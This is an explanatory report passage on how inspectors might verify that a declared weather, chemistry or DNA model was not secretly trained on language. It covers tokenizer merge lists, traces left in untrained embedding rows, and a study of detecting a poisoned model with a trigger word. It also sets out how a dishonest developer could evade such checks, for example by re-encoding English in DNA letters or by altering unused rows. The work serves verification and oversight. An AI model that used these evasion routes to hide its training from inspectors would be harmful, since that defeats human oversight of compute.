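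Google's WeatherNext 3, released in August 2026, has the most varied inputs and outputs of the four. It takes in ordinary weather fields and satellite images in 11 visible and infrared bands (Rasp, Babenko and colleagues, 2026, *WeatherNext 3*). It predicts the next satellite images, temperatures at weather stations, and the position and strength of tropical cyclones. It also has an output for direct sunlight under a clear sky, which the developers withheld from users because it performed so badly. Google's public specification doesn't list that output, but anyone who examined the model would find it.

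A channel may also contain little real data. Satellite images were unavailable for the older training years, so Rasp and colleagues filled those channels with an average value. They also hid some other inputs in 90% of training examples, because those inputs are missing at the start of a real forecast and the model needed to learn to work without them.

These models are small by the standards of the proposed treaty. The developers' reported hardware and training times, combined with the chips' peak speeds, give an upper limit on the computation used. For GraphCast, AIFS ENS v2 and Aurora's original pretraining, the limit is about 2 × 10²² FLOP each. Chips rarely sustain even half their peak speed, so all three probably fell below the 10²² line where approval begins. For the two copies of WeatherNext 3 together, the limit is about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, which would require approval but not a carve-out.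 If a developer declared a weather run of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, an inspector would have good reason to ask what the extra computation was for, even if the channel list looked convincing. But weather models are growing, and a large amount of computation alone would not show that the declaration was false.

### Models of atoms and molecules

Chemists use a different kind of physics model to calculate the forces between atoms. One such model, Meta's UMA, is a fast substitute for density functional theory, a standard but slow method based on quantum mechanics. Wood, Dzamba and colleagues (*UMA*, 2025) trained it on about 500 million atomic structures, with a planned compute budget of around 10²² FLOP.

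UMA takes in the position and atomic number of every atom, the total charge and spin, and a label for the kind of calculation it should imitate. It returns the energy of the structure, the force on each atom and, optionally, the stress in the material. The atomic number works much like a token because it selects the model's initial values for that atom. Each layer then passes information between atoms less than 6 ångströms apart, a distance of a few chemical bonds.

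The forces have to satisfy a rule called equivariance:

f(Rx) = R f(x)

Here x is the set of atomic positions, R is a rotation, and f is the function that calculates the forces. Rotating a water molecule by 90 degrees must also rotate the force on each atom by 90 degrees. The energy is a single number without a direction, so it must stay the same: E(Rx) = E(x).

An ordinary network can learn this rule approximately by training on molecules in many orientations. An equivariant network satisfies it whatever its weights are, even before training. It represents each atom with both plain numbers and directional quantities, and its layers may combine them only in ways that preserve the rule. This also restricts what a developer can add later. To give UMA more parameters without slowing it down, Wood and colleagues chose a mixture of linear operations, partly because this kept the network equivariant.

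Physical space is therefore part of such a network's calculation, and language has nothing that corresponds to a rotation. Suppose someone represented "dog bites man" as three evenly spaced atoms in a straight line, with a different kind of atom for each word. Rotating the line by 180 degrees gives "man bites dog", and the network must assign both the same energy. An asymmetrical arrangement would avoid this problem, so an equivariant network could still handle language, but the developer would have to work around a restriction that helps with molecules and not with sentences.

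Structure predictors show that scientific models don't always need built-in equivariance. AlphaFold 3, which Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs published in 2024, takes in the sequences of proteins, DNA and RNA and the chemical make-up of small molecules, and returns a position for every atom. Its predecessor had equivariance built into the part that produces the structure, but AlphaFold 3 uses a more ordinary network there, trained on randomly rotated examples.

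The core of AlphaFold 3 is still unusual, because it keeps a separate description of every pair of tokens and updates each pair by looking at every possible third token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, each round of updates would cover a million pairs and about a billion triples. An ordinary transformer also compares pairs, but it doesn't run through all the triples. Using AlphaFold 3's design for language would therefore take a great deal of computation on long texts.

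### Is there room for text in a weather grid?

It is tempting to think that a model without a vocabulary cannot take in text at all. But one GraphCast state contains

1,038,240 × 227 = 235,680,480 numbers.

If each number stood for one character, a single weather state could hold about 40 million English words, or some 400 novels. Lam and colleagues developed the model with 39 years of weather, which contain about 57,000 states at six-hour intervals, or 13 trillion numbers. Evo 2 was trained on fewer tokens, 9.3 trillion.

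Channel names don't prevent this either. A network receives numbers in a fixed order, and the label "temperature at 500 hectopascals" exists only in the code and documentation. Some of WeatherNext 3's channels, for example, hold photographs of the Earth, and they could also hold photographs of a printed page.

The rescaling figures, which are the average and spread that the program uses for each channel, are slightly better evidence. For a real weather model, an inspector could recalculate them from the public ERA5 dataset. The developer would have to explain a mismatch, but a match would prove little because a dishonest developer could recalculate the figures too.

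The number of channels is weak evidence for the same reason. An accurate channel list can change from one version of a model to the next, as it did for AIFS and Aurora, and extra channels add very few parameters. Each variable in the original Aurora uses about 16,000 input weights. All twelve variables, including three fixed ones such as soil type, use about 200,000, or one in 6,600 of the model's 1.3 billion parameters.

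Producing coherent text in GraphCast's output would be harder than filling the same space with characters, because GraphCast predicts all the numbers in the next state at once. It would have to predict each character without using the others predicted in the same step. A chatbot avoids this problem by producing one token at a time, each based on the tokens before it.

GraphCast could also produce one token per step, but each token would then need a pass through the whole model. The layer sizes and numbers of links that Lam and colleagues give imply that a pass takes roughly 3 × 10¹³ operations, about ten thousand times as many as GPT-2 XL needs per token. A smaller grid would reduce the computation, but the model would then look less like a global weather model.

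The mesh would also make it harder for GraphCast to process text. About 492 million numbers enter the encoder, but the mesh holds only about 21 million (512 at each node), and information can travel between distant grid points only through the mesh. This works for weather because neighbouring points usually have similar values, so a mesh node can summarise the 25 or so grid points around it. Neighbouring characters in a text are not similar in that way. Lam and colleagues tested GraphCast only on weather, so their results don't show how much this compression would reduce language ability.

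### What the output head and the loss add

The loss is the measure of error used to train a model. A language model's loss normally depends on how much probability the model gave to the correct token. Weather models are trained to reduce numerical error instead, and a loss designed for numbers can work poorly for letters.

Under a squared-error loss, a model's best prediction is the average of the possible outcomes. If a program numbers the letters from 1 to 26 and the next letter is equally likely to be A or Z, the best prediction is 13.5, which falls between M and N. The same averaging blurs weather maps. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts became smoother at longer range as the future grew more uncertain.

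A model trained with a squared-error loss can still learn to predict text if each letter has its own output channel, with a target of 1 for the correct letter and 0 for the others. The average target for each channel, which the loss trains the model to predict, is then the probability of that letter, as a language model should output. GraphCast has more than enough channels for the alphabet. A squared-error loss is therefore only modest evidence against language training.

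WeatherNext 3 has a loss that suits uncertain forecasts better. For each quantity, the program draws two forecasts, x₁ and x₂, and compares them with the actual value y:

loss = ½(|x₁ − y| + |x₂ − y|) − ½|x₁ − x₂|

The first part rewards forecasts close to the truth, and the second rewards differences between the two forecasts, so the model scores best when the spread of its forecasts matches the real uncertainty. This formula also treats the output as a quantity on a scale. It would make sense for letters only if the developer represented them suitably, which Rasp and colleagues did not try.

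The loss weights are more specific to weather. In GraphCast, the nine pressure levels highest in the atmosphere account for 54 of the 227 channels but only 0.66% of the total weight, because the air there is thin. If a developer filled all the channels with text and kept these weights, about a quarter of the text would barely affect training. But changing the weights takes a few lines of code, so they are useful evidence only if the inspector knows that the actual run used them.

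As with ESM-2's interchangeable heads, the head that an inspector finds may have had little part in training the core. Rasp and colleagues trained the weather-station head for 16,000 of the model's 591,000 training steps and kept the core frozen throughout, so the station data never changed the core. A head that did help to train the core may also be missing from the finished model. Wood and colleagues first trained UMA with a head that predicted forces directly, then removed that head and calculated the forces from the energy.

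### How much the core itself can show

The core does almost all the computation, so a core that suits only physics would be far better evidence of what a model was trained on than a list of channels. Core designs differ widely in how specialised they are.

GraphCast's Earth-shaped mesh is weaker evidence of what the model was trained on than it appears, because the model's 36.7 million parameters do not contain that shape. Within a layer, the program applies the same small network to every link in the mesh, so the number of weights doesn't depend on the number of nodes or how they connect. Lam and colleagues point out that the encoder and decoder can work with other arrangements of points. WeatherNext 3 uses this flexibility. Its developers trained it first on a one-degree grid, then on quarter-degree and tenth-degree grids, rescaling the incoming signals each time.

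An inspector with only the weights therefore could not be sure that the model was built for a globe. The training code would show this, because it has to build the mesh before the model can run.

A graph network's pattern of links is better evidence of what it was trained on than the term "graph network" itself. A transformer lets every token exchange information with every other token, or only with earlier ones in a chatbot. Developers often remove some of these connections to save memory, and Lam and colleagues note that the result is similar in effect to a graph network. A graph network could process text naturally if each node stood for a word and was linked to the words before it. But a mesh that wraps around a sphere has no first or last node, so a developer who kept it for language would have to impose an order.

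An equivariant core is stronger evidence because the restriction is built into the layers' arithmetic. A developer could put text into the parts that have no direction, but the directional parts would use computation without helping. UMA's short range would make text even harder to process, since information can move only a few bonds' distance per layer, while a sentence may depend on something many pages earlier. Wood and colleagues tested UMA only on chemistry and materials, so their work doesn't show how inefficient it would be on text. An equivariant design would appeal to a chatbot developer only if that inefficiency were small.

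The evidence is weakest for a model that cuts its grid into patches and feeds them to a transformer. Microsoft's *Source code for aurora.model.aurora* sets the patch size to 4 × 4 grid points, so a quarter-degree map, with one edge row left out, divides into 180 × 360 = 64,800 patches. The input layer turns the values in each patch into a list of 512 numbers, much as an embedding matrix does for a word. The core then works on these lists and doesn't need information about where they came from.

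Aurora's core has some features that suit the atmosphere. It first condenses the pressure levels into a few layers, then compares each patch with others in a small three-dimensional window. These windows wrap around the left and right edges of the map. A plain transformer lacks these features. Image models also cut their input into patches, and language models use essentially the same layers, so a developer could replace the patch layer with a table of words without changing the core. Some developers do the reverse and give new scientific inputs to a core trained on language.

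Patches and a transformer give a likelihood ratio close to 1, because an honest weather developer may well choose them and a dishonest one may do the same with almost no disadvantage. The ratio for an equivariant core should be well above 1, provided the inspector can confirm that this core was the one the chips trained.

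## What do the trained weights record about the data?

A vocabulary shows what a model could accept. The order in which the tokenizer acquired its entries and the weights learned for each entry provide some evidence of what the model did receive.

### The order of the merges

Byte-pair encoding, used to build the vocabularies of ProtGPT2 and most language models, creates tokens by repeatedly merging the most frequent pair of adjacent tokens. Most tokenizers save these merges in a merge list so they can apply them in the same order to new text.

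Each merge in a tokenizer joins the pair of tokens that was most common in the data at that point. The 52nd merge in the tokenizer of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, joins a semicolon to a line break. Lines of code often end in a semicolon and lines of prose hardly ever do, so the data must have contained a lot of code.

Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, turned this kind of reasoning into a calculation. They take equal-sized samples of every kind of data that might be in the mixture, apply the merges to the samples, and count the pairs at each step. If α_i is the unknown share of kind i, and c_i(p) is the number of times pair p occurs in its sample, then the pair m that the tokenizer merged next must satisfy

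Σ_i α_i c_i(m) ≥ Σ_i α_i c_i(p) for every other pair p.

Suppose, for illustration, that "th" occurs 30 times per thousand characters in English and 10 times in code, while a semicolon before a line break occurs 25 times in code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged the semicolon pair first, then 25 × code ≥ 10 × code + 30 × English, so at least two thirds of the data was code. A single merge gives only a bound, but thousands of merges, each compared with every rival pair, narrow the possible shares to a very small range. The shares can then be estimated with a linear programme, a standard method for finding the best solution under many such inequalities. Because the samples are never exactly the data that the developer used, a few inequalities will conflict, so the programme allows violations and finds the shares that minimise their total.

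To test the method, Hayase and colleagues trained tokenizers on 10 gigabytes of data in known proportions, 100 tokenizers for each setting. The typical error in a language's share was about 0.02 percentage points with five human languages and about 0.06 points with five programming languages. The error was about 1.3 points for five sources such as books, Wikipedia and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. Random guessing is off by about 20 points. A simpler method, which assigns every token in the vocabulary to the language where it is most common and then counts each language's tokens, was off by about 9 points.

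The method's accuracy depends on how closely the samples match the training data. When Hayase and colleagues used Wikipedia articles to analyse tokenizers trained on web pages in ten languages, the typical error rose from 0.015 points to 1.7. That would still be accurate enough to tell a protein collection from an English one. They didn't test biological data, but the method should easily separate DNA from English because the two share so few frequent pairs. It could work on ProtGPT2 or on the DNA vocabularies of Huang and colleagues, but not on ESM-2 or Evo 2, which read single characters and so have no merges to analyse.

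### The tokenizer's data and the model's data

The calculation's results for commercial tokenizers mostly fit what the developers had disclosed. By this estimate, GPT-2's tokenizer was trained on data that was 99% English, GPT-3.5's on data that was 63% code, and GPT-4o's on data that was 39% non-English text.

A tokenizer's training data doesn't always match the model's. Meta reported that books made up 4.5% of the training data for LLaMA, its 2023 language model, but Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23.1% of the tokenizer's. They suspect that Meta trained the tokenizer on a different mixture with many more books. Many developers don't train a tokenizer at all. The first 100,000 merges of Llama 3's tokenizer are copied from GPT-3.5's and reflect data that OpenAI chose, so only the last 27,744 reflect Meta's choices.

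Even a striking token may reflect very little data. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several odd tokens of StarCoder2, an open model for computer code, to a single document each. One was a list, sorted by dialect, of solutions to a Wordle game, and it had put Swiss German words into the vocabulary.

The merge list can also be missing for honest reasons. In *Train It and Forget It*, Sawada and Goyal (2025) took Qwen2-7B, a Chinese language model trained on text divided by a merge list, and ran it without the list. Their simplest replacement reads each word from the left and always takes the longest matching piece in the vocabulary. With no retraining, the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, rose from 65.6% to 70.5%, while its quality score for Czech-to-English translation fell from 0.685 to 0.633. Sawada and Goyal recommend dropping the list to protect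 against the analysis by Hayase and colleagues, though they concede that this makes models less transparent. An inspector who wants the list would have to ask for it explicitly.

Tokenizers usually number tokens in the order they create them, so a vocabulary that keeps its original numbering still preserves some of that order. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Speculating LLMs' Chinese Training Data Pollution from Their Tokens*, used these numbers to estimate how common particular phrases were in the training data. They trained tokenizers on public collections, plotted each token's frequency against its number, and fitted an upper bound, a lower bound and a median. GPT-4o's vocabulary contains more than 1,600 tokens of three or more Chinese characters, and Zhang and colleagues classed 773 of them as pollution, mostly from gambling and pornography sites. From the number of one such token,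 the name of an adult film actress, they estimated that related pages made up about 0.5% of GPT-4o's Chinese data. OpenAI has not published that data, so outsiders cannot check the figure directly, but Zhang and colleagues reproduced such tokens by adding similar pages to public data.

The same tokens also show how much a model's training data can differ from its tokenizer's. GPT-4o succeeded 96% of the time when asked to repeat ordinary long Chinese tokens, but only 54% of the time with polluted ones. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the polluted phrases were common in the early training data and nearly absent from later stages.

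### Why an unused token leaves a trace

The rows of the embedding matrix and the output head are better evidence of what a model received than the merge list is, because they change during the model's own training. The training program adjusts them using the gradient, the list of corrections it calculates for every weight.

On the input side, a token's row takes part in the calculation only when that token occurs in the data. If it never occurs, its gradient is zero at every step, and the row keeps the small random values it started with. Many developers also use weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step to discourage extreme values. An unused row then has nothing to offset the shrinkage, and after T steps

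length of row = starting length × (1 − ηλ)^T

where η is the learning rate, the size of the corrections, and λ is the strength of the decay. With η = 0.0003 and λ = 0.1, both ordinary values, the row has shrunk to about 5% of its starting length after 100,000 steps.

On the output side, every row changes at every step. The score of token j is the product of its row w_j with h, the vector that the core delivers at that position. For the usual language-model loss, the gradient is

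gradient of w_j = Σ (p_j − y_j) h

summed over all positions in the batch. Here p_j is the probability that the model gave to token j, and y_j is 1 if j was the correct answer and 0 if it wasn't. For a token that never occurs, y_j is always 0. Every correction therefore pushes w_j away from h, in proportion to the probability wrongly given to j. All unused tokens get nearly the same pushes, so their rows end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

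An inspector can check for both effects without running the model, by looking for very short rows in the embedding matrix and for rows in the output head that point in about the same direction as those of tokens known to be unused. Some models use a single matrix as both the embedding and the output head. In those models the first sign is unreliable because the output corrections alter the shared rows, so the inspector has only the second to use.

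### How well the traces match the data

Land and Bartolo looked for under-trained tokens in a wide range of open language models. They ranked the tokens in each vocabulary by the length of their input rows or, for models that use the same matrix for input and output, by how closely their rows aligned with those of tokens known to be unused. They then took the 2% of tokens that looked least trained and prompted the model to repeat each one. They counted a token as confirmed under-trained if the model never gave it a probability of at least 1%. Severely under-trained tokens typically made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary.

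One of the models was OLMo 1.7, from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its training data, so Land and Bartolo could compare the rows with actual token counts. The rows and counts matched closely over ten orders of magnitude, for common tokens as well as rare ones. When Land and Bartolo ran the repetition test on the whole vocabulary, 191 of 49,575 tokens failed, and 175 of those were among the 2% they had already identified from the weights.

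Models that share a tokenizer show that the rows follow the model's data and not the tokenizer's.

| Tokenizer | Model | Confirmed among the least-trained 2% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's | GPT-2 XL | 67 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | Phi-2 | 103 of 999 |
| GPT-2's | GPT-J | 200 of 999 |
| GPT-NeoX's | GPT-NeoX | 10 of 993 |
| GPT-NeoX's | OLMo 1.7 | 178 of 993 |

GPT-NeoX and its tokenizer were trained on the same dataset, and almost every token was used at least some of the time. OLMo reuses that tokenizer but was trained on different data. SolidGoldMagikarp, the best-known odd token, failed the test in GPT-J and Phi-2 but is not on the confirmed list for GPT-2.

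However, an inspector would need to know how weight decay was applied during training before inferring anything from a row's length. GPT-NeoX applied it only to rows that the current batch used, so its unused rows stayed short but did not shrink towards zero. The first version of OLMo applied no weight decay, so Land and Bartolo had to rely on its output rows.

For the output rows, the inspector also needs tokens known to be absent from the training data. *MUTANT* (2025), a study of tokenizers for Indian languages, added a few dummy tokens to the vocabulary before training for this purpose. Tokens for the byte values 245 to 255 can also serve, because UTF-8, the standard text encoding, never uses those values.

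### What odd tokens revealed about gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss, its first open language models since GPT-2. The model card (OpenAI, *gpt-oss*) briefly describes the training data as text-only, with trillions of tokens and a focus on science, coding and general knowledge. *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (Finke, 2025) examines the embedding matrix to find out more.

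About 936 rows had lengths around 2, while the longest exceeded 200. The short rows belonged to tokens that OpenAI had reserved and to a handful of single bytes, including all those from 245 to 255, as the gradient argument predicts. Finke points out that such rows could also show how long training lasted. An inspector who knows the learning rate and the decay could solve the shrinkage formula for T and compare the result with the declared length of the run.

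Among tokens outside the basic Latin alphabet, many of the longest rows belonged to terms from Chinese gambling and adult websites. Finke gave the 50 Chinese tokens with the longest rows to gpt-oss and GPT-5, which use nearly the same vocabulary, and asked each model four times for a translation. Every model recognised some of the tokens, including the name of a nationalist website, and none recognised certain others. A model could hardly translate a phrase that was absent from its training data, so Finke concludes that the recognised phrases were in the data. The models also recognised phrases more often when they had more search hits on GitHub, a site for sharing code (a correlation of 0.45), which is weak evidence that OpenAI had collected data there.

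But if the unrecognised tokens were rare or absent in training, their rows should have been short, and Finke has no explanation for their length. Commenters on the post objected that several things affect row length and that the argument from weight decay assumes separate input and output matrices. The short rows in gpt-oss fit the theory well, but a long row doesn't prove that its token appeared often in training.

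It is easy to make similar mistakes with the output head. In *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!*, Miyashita (2026) applied singular value decomposition to the heads of three language models. This method finds the main directions along which a table's rows vary, and Miyashita listed the tokens at the end of each direction. In gpt-oss the lists included punctuation, software terms and Chinese characters. The tightest cluster in Google's Gemma 2 consisted of English words with the long s of eighteenth-century printing, and the tightest in Qwen2.5 consisted of Korean characters. Miyashita infers that Google trained Gemma on a substantial volume of old books and that Alibaba trained Qwen on a large volume of Korean.

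Tight clusters seem at least as likely to come from words that were missing from the training data as from words that were common in it. Unused output rows all drift in the same direction, so they form tight clusters. Land and Bartolo found words with a long s among the under-trained tokens of the first Gemma models, and Korean characters that never occur in normal text among those of an earlier Qwen. Miyashita's measure of tightness, the average similarity between the rows, can't distinguish common words from missing ones. An inspector who found a tight cluster of English words in a declared protein model would have to determine which kind they were before drawing any conclusion.

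In a more direct demonstration from the Alan Turing Institute, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*) trained two small language models, one on clean text and the other with poisoned examples mixed in. The poisoned examples taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger word. The researchers then gave both sets of weights as plain text to GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from September 2026, and asked which model was poisoned. Astra could not run either model. It was right in all 10 attempts, each time because a few special tokens that hardly ever appear in normal text had trained input rows in one model and untrained ones in the other. Astra wrongly took those tokens for the trigger. Their rows had probably been trained by the gibberish, which consisted of random tokens from the whole vocabulary. The rows were evidence that one model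 had received unusual data, but not of what the data was for.

When Goworek and colleagues instead added the poison by briefly training the clean model further, Astra picked the right one in only 7 of 10 attempts, which could easily be luck.

### Spare rows are normal

An embedding matrix often has more rows than its tokenizer has tokens. Developers round the vocabulary size up because graphics chips multiply matrices in fixed-size blocks, and a matrix fits those blocks better when its row count is a multiple of 64 or 128. GPT-J has 50,400 rows but uses GPT-2's 50,257 tokens. Qwen2.5 has 151,936 rows, a multiple of 128 and about 290 more than its tokenizer has entries. The vocabulary sizes of gpt-oss (201,088) and Evo 2 (512) are also multiples of 128. ESMC has 64 rows for about three dozen symbols, probably for the same reason.

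Spare rows are therefore not a sign of a hidden vocabulary. They are certain not to have appeared in the training data, so they provide a reference for judging all the other rows. A spare row that looked trained would suggest an undeclared token, since no declared token could have trained it.

### What Evo 2's 512 rows should look like

Evo 2 suits this test because its tokenizer accepts any text and gives each character its own row, with no merges to complicate the result. (In gpt-oss, two bytes that occur in ordinary text still have very short rows, presumably because the tokenizer always merges them with a neighbour.) The developers also described the data in enough detail to predict which rows should look trained. The data was DNA with taxonomic tags, and they trained the model to predict only the DNA, always in capitals.

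| Rows | After DNA and taxonomic tags | After ordinary English as well |
|---|---|---|
| A, C, G, T | Trained as inputs and outputs | The same |
| a, c, g, t | Trained as inputs only | Trained as both |
| Other capitals, and the tags' punctuation | Trained as inputs only | Capitals and semicolon trained as both |
| @ and # | Trained as inputs only | Perhaps lightly trained as outputs |
| e, i, l, o, space and comma | Untrained | Trained as both |
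| Bytes 245 to 255 | Untrained | Untrained |
| Rows above the 256 byte values | Untrained, apart from any special tokens | The same |

The lowercase letters e, i, l and o are the most useful for detecting English text in the training data. They make up nearly a third of all letters in English, but the standard code for genome files doesn't use them, even though it has letters besides A, C, G and T for uncertain positions, such as R for "A or G". The space is almost as useful, provided that no tag contains one.

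Comparing the input and output rows provides a second check. If the tags were used only as input and never as prediction targets, their letters should have trained input rows and untrained output rows. If both sets of rows looked trained, the model must also have been trained to predict those letters, which the declared method rules out. This check works only if Evo 2 has separate input and output matrices. A shared matrix would mix the two effects in the rows for the tag letters, but the row for "e" should still align with the 256 or so rows that correspond to no byte.

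All this is a prediction. It isn't clear whether anyone has run the test on Evo 2, though its public weights make this possible. Land and Bartolo examined only language models, and the most similar experiment among the studies above, by Goworek and colleagues, also used text.

The test would probably be very sensitive, which has a drawback. If just 0.001% of Evo 2's 9.3 trillion tokens were stray English, for example from description lines left in the genome files by mistake, the model would have seen the letter e about nine million times, and the row for e would look trained. A trained row for e would therefore be a reason to ask how much text there was, but would not by itself show that the declaration was false. The close match between rows and counts in OLMo suggests that an inspector might get a rough estimate of the amount from the rows themselves, but the long rows in gpt-oss are a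 reason not to rely on that estimate.

For ESM-2 the question would be one of degree, because English in capitals uses the same letters as proteins. The most useful letters to check would be O and U, which rarely occur in proteins but together make up about a tenth of the letters in English.

Weather models have no token rows, but the gradient argument also applies to their input channels. The correction to an input weight is proportional to the value that arrives through it, so a channel that is always zero produces no corrections to its weights. Goworek and colleagues show the effect in small game-playing networks, where each input stands for one kind of object at one place on the board. Inputs that were never active kept their small starting weights, and a plot of the first layer resembled a map of where the objects had been. One network was trained only briefly on a Whac-A-Mole game and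 had used six of the nine holes. Astra identified exactly those six from the weights.

An inspector could use this to find channels that a developer declared but never filled. GraphCast applies the same input weights at every grid point, so an inspector could use them to detect an unused channel but not an unused part of the globe. A channel's trained weights show only that its values varied and don't establish that they were temperatures.

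### Reading the rest of the weights

No row in the core belongs to a particular token. Researchers have made some progress in inferring training data from the core's weights too, mostly with small models or small changes.

In *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights*, Morris, Yin and colleagues (2025) start with two versions of a model, from before and after additional training. They use gradients to search a large public collection of web documents for those that best match the change in the weights, then train the earlier version on those documents and see how close it comes to the later one. In a test of sorting news stories by topic, a model trained on randomly chosen documents scored 65%, one trained on the selected documents 80%, and the reference model 88%. In a second test, on web documents, the selected data reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts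 text, from 3.3 to 2.3, compared with 2.0 for the reference model.

The method finds data that has a similar effect to the true training data, even if none of the true data is in the collection. That may be enough for an inspector, who needs to know whether the data was English or DNA, not which pages it came from. The method needs two versions of the model, and the MIRI draft lets inspectors ask for checkpoints. But Morris and colleagues studied additional training on existing language models, which is very different from training a scientific model from scratch on trillions of tokens. Other work, such as *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), compares whole models to test whether one developer trained a model independently of another's.

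In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported that GPT-6 Astra could often identify what a small network had learned by reading its weights. In one experiment, they trained three small models to predict text one character at a time, one on Python code, one on English and one on Japanese in Latin letters. They then removed the input and output layers and gave Astra only the four middle blocks. Astra identified the right kind of text in all six attempts. If this held for large models, an inspector could identify the kind of data a model was trained on even after someone had replaced its input and output layers.

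The MIT result has not held up well so far. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) repeated the experiment with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and three newly trained models of the same kinds. Claude answered "English" in all 15 attempts, whichever model it was given, so its likelihood ratio as a detector of English was exactly 1. It did recognise all 10 untrained networks as untrained, and in all 15 attempts on the text models its answer included the part of the network that copies earlier characters. Kundu concludes that Claude can read structure from weights but falls back on the most familiar answer when asked about data. The two studies used different AI models and different networks, so Kundu's result doesn't refute the MIT one, but the MIT team made only two attempts per network and reported no controls.

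Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found the same tendency with image classifiers. Given the weights of a network trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs, Claude named CIFAR-10 with 90% confidence. It gave the same answer for three networks trained on pictures of fast food, and mistook a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for one that recognised animals. When Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude still guessed CIFAR-10, but with 45% confidence. An LLM's correct answer is therefore weak evidence unless the inspector knows how often it gives the same answer for networks trained on other data.

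### Altered rows and re-encoded text

The test of token rows assumes that the inspector has the rows that training produced, but even honest developers change them. Miyashita found that the later training that turned Qwen2.5 into a chatbot substantially rearranged its output head, while the same stage barely changed Gemma 2's. Kundu trained some models with the embedding matrix frozen, so those rows contain no record of that training. A dishonest developer can also alter rows that the declared field never uses without affecting the model's performance in that field. Untrained-looking rows are therefore good evidence only if the inspector knows that the weights came straight from the training run. Several checkpoints showing the rows shrinking at the expected rate would help.

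The other gap exists even without tampering. Searching for trained rows among familiar characters reveals text only if the model received the text in those characters. English re-encoded in the four DNA letters would train only the rows for A, C, G and T, and the remaining 508 rows would look the same as after training on DNA alone.

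## Can a model learn language through a scientific alphabet?

English encoded in the four DNA letters would pass a check of the token rows, but this matters to an inspector only if a model can learn language in that form. The closest evidence comes from engineers who want to avoid word pieces for ordinary reasons, such as handling spelling mistakes, rare languages and long documents. Their results suggest that a model can learn language through a small alphabet if the encoding preserves the patterns of the text. The alphabet mainly affects how much computation the learning takes.

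### Token names carry no information

Suppose a developer trains the same model twice on the same data. Before the second run, a program shuffles the token numbers, so that every token i becomes token π(i), where π is one fixed shuffle of the vocabulary. At the start of training, the rows of the embedding matrix and the output head are random draws from a single distribution. A random start with its rows shuffled is therefore exactly as probable as the original start. Give the second run that shuffled start and the same core, so that

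row of token π(i) in run 2 = row of token i in run 1.

For any passage, both runs now look up the same vectors, calculate the same error and make the same corrections. The equation therefore still holds after the first step and, by the same reasoning, after every later one. So each possible result of the first run has an equally probable counterpart in the second, with an identical core and shuffled rows. Two real runs would start from different random values and end with different weights, but no test of the core could show which run had the shuffled numbering.

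The argument requires that the model start from random weights and that the training program treat all tokens alike. Real programs make a few exceptions. For example, Evo 2's doesn't count errors on its tags. The argument doesn't apply to a core that has already learned language, because that core has adapted to particular rows.

Labelling a token "G" or "leucine" has no effect on what the model learns. The model learns only from how often each symbol occurs, which symbols follow it, and at what distance. An inspector also has to look in those patterns for evidence about the data.

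Changing the order of the symbols harms learning, unlike changing their names. Lee, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Efficiency Gap in Byte Modeling*, trained language models on text reordered by a fixed shuffle. The shuffle hurt byte-level models much more than word-piece models, since a word piece keeps its letters together wherever it lands. When the shuffle moved bytes only within blocks of eight, the byte model recovered most.

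### What a small alphabet costs

A byte carries 8 bits, and a symbol from an alphabet of k letters carries at most log₂ k bits, so

symbols per byte = 8 / log₂ k.

This gives 4 symbols per byte for a four-letter alphabet and about 1.85 for a twenty-letter one. A word piece, by contrast, covers about four characters. The last column below gives the size of a word-piece run that would train the same model on the same amount of text.

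| Alphabet | Symbols for 1,000 characters of English | Cost relative to word pieces | What 10²⁴ FLOP buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces | 250 | 1 | 10²⁴ |
| Bytes | 1,000 | 4 | 2.5 × 10²³ |
| 20 letters | 1,850 | 7.4 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
| 4 letters | 4,000 | 16 | 6 × 10²² |

The table assumes that every symbol takes the same amount of computation to process. A large vocabulary needs a large output layer, while a long sequence needs more comparisons between positions. These opposing effects nearly cancelled in the models that Marathe, Pagnoni and colleagues (2026) trained for *Breaking the Token Ceiling*. Training took 8.18 billion operations per word piece and 8.81 billion per byte, with the same layers between input and output.

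Four characters per word piece is also a round figure. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (Limisiewicz, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 averages 4.57 bytes per word piece on plain English. At that average, a four-letter alphabet would need about 18 symbols per word piece instead of 16. Both counts allow for all 256 byte values, so a code for fewer characters could be shorter. ESM-2's alphabet would need only about one symbol per letter, because it can already spell most English words in capitals.

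A developer who needed sixteen times the computation to train on the same text could shrink both the model and the text, rather than cut the text alone by a factor of sixteen. Limisiewicz and colleagues found that the best balance for English is around 60 bytes of text per parameter, however finely the tokenizer divides the text. If that also held for a four-letter alphabet, which they did not test, the best use of the original amount of computation would be a model a quarter of the size, trained on a quarter of the text.

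Long sequences also use up the model's context. Most of Evo 2's training used stretches of 1,024 tokens. In a four-letter code, each would hold 256 characters, or about 45 English words. A model trained only on such stretches would have little chance to learn how the sentences in a paragraph relate to each other. The length of the stretches in a declared DNA run is therefore worth an inspector's attention, although honest DNA developers also want long stretches.

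The table shows only how much text goes through the model. Experiments are needed to measure how much the model learns from that text, and those done so far have used bytes.

### Language models without word pieces

Google's *ByT5* (2021) showed early on that the idea was workable. It took mT5, a word-piece model for more than a hundred languages, replaced the vocabulary with the 256 byte values and changed as little else as possible. It also found that byte-level models benefit from more layers in the part that reads the input. *You Can Learn Tokenization End-to-End with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that ByT5 matched word-piece performance, but that its computational demands made long sequences impractical.

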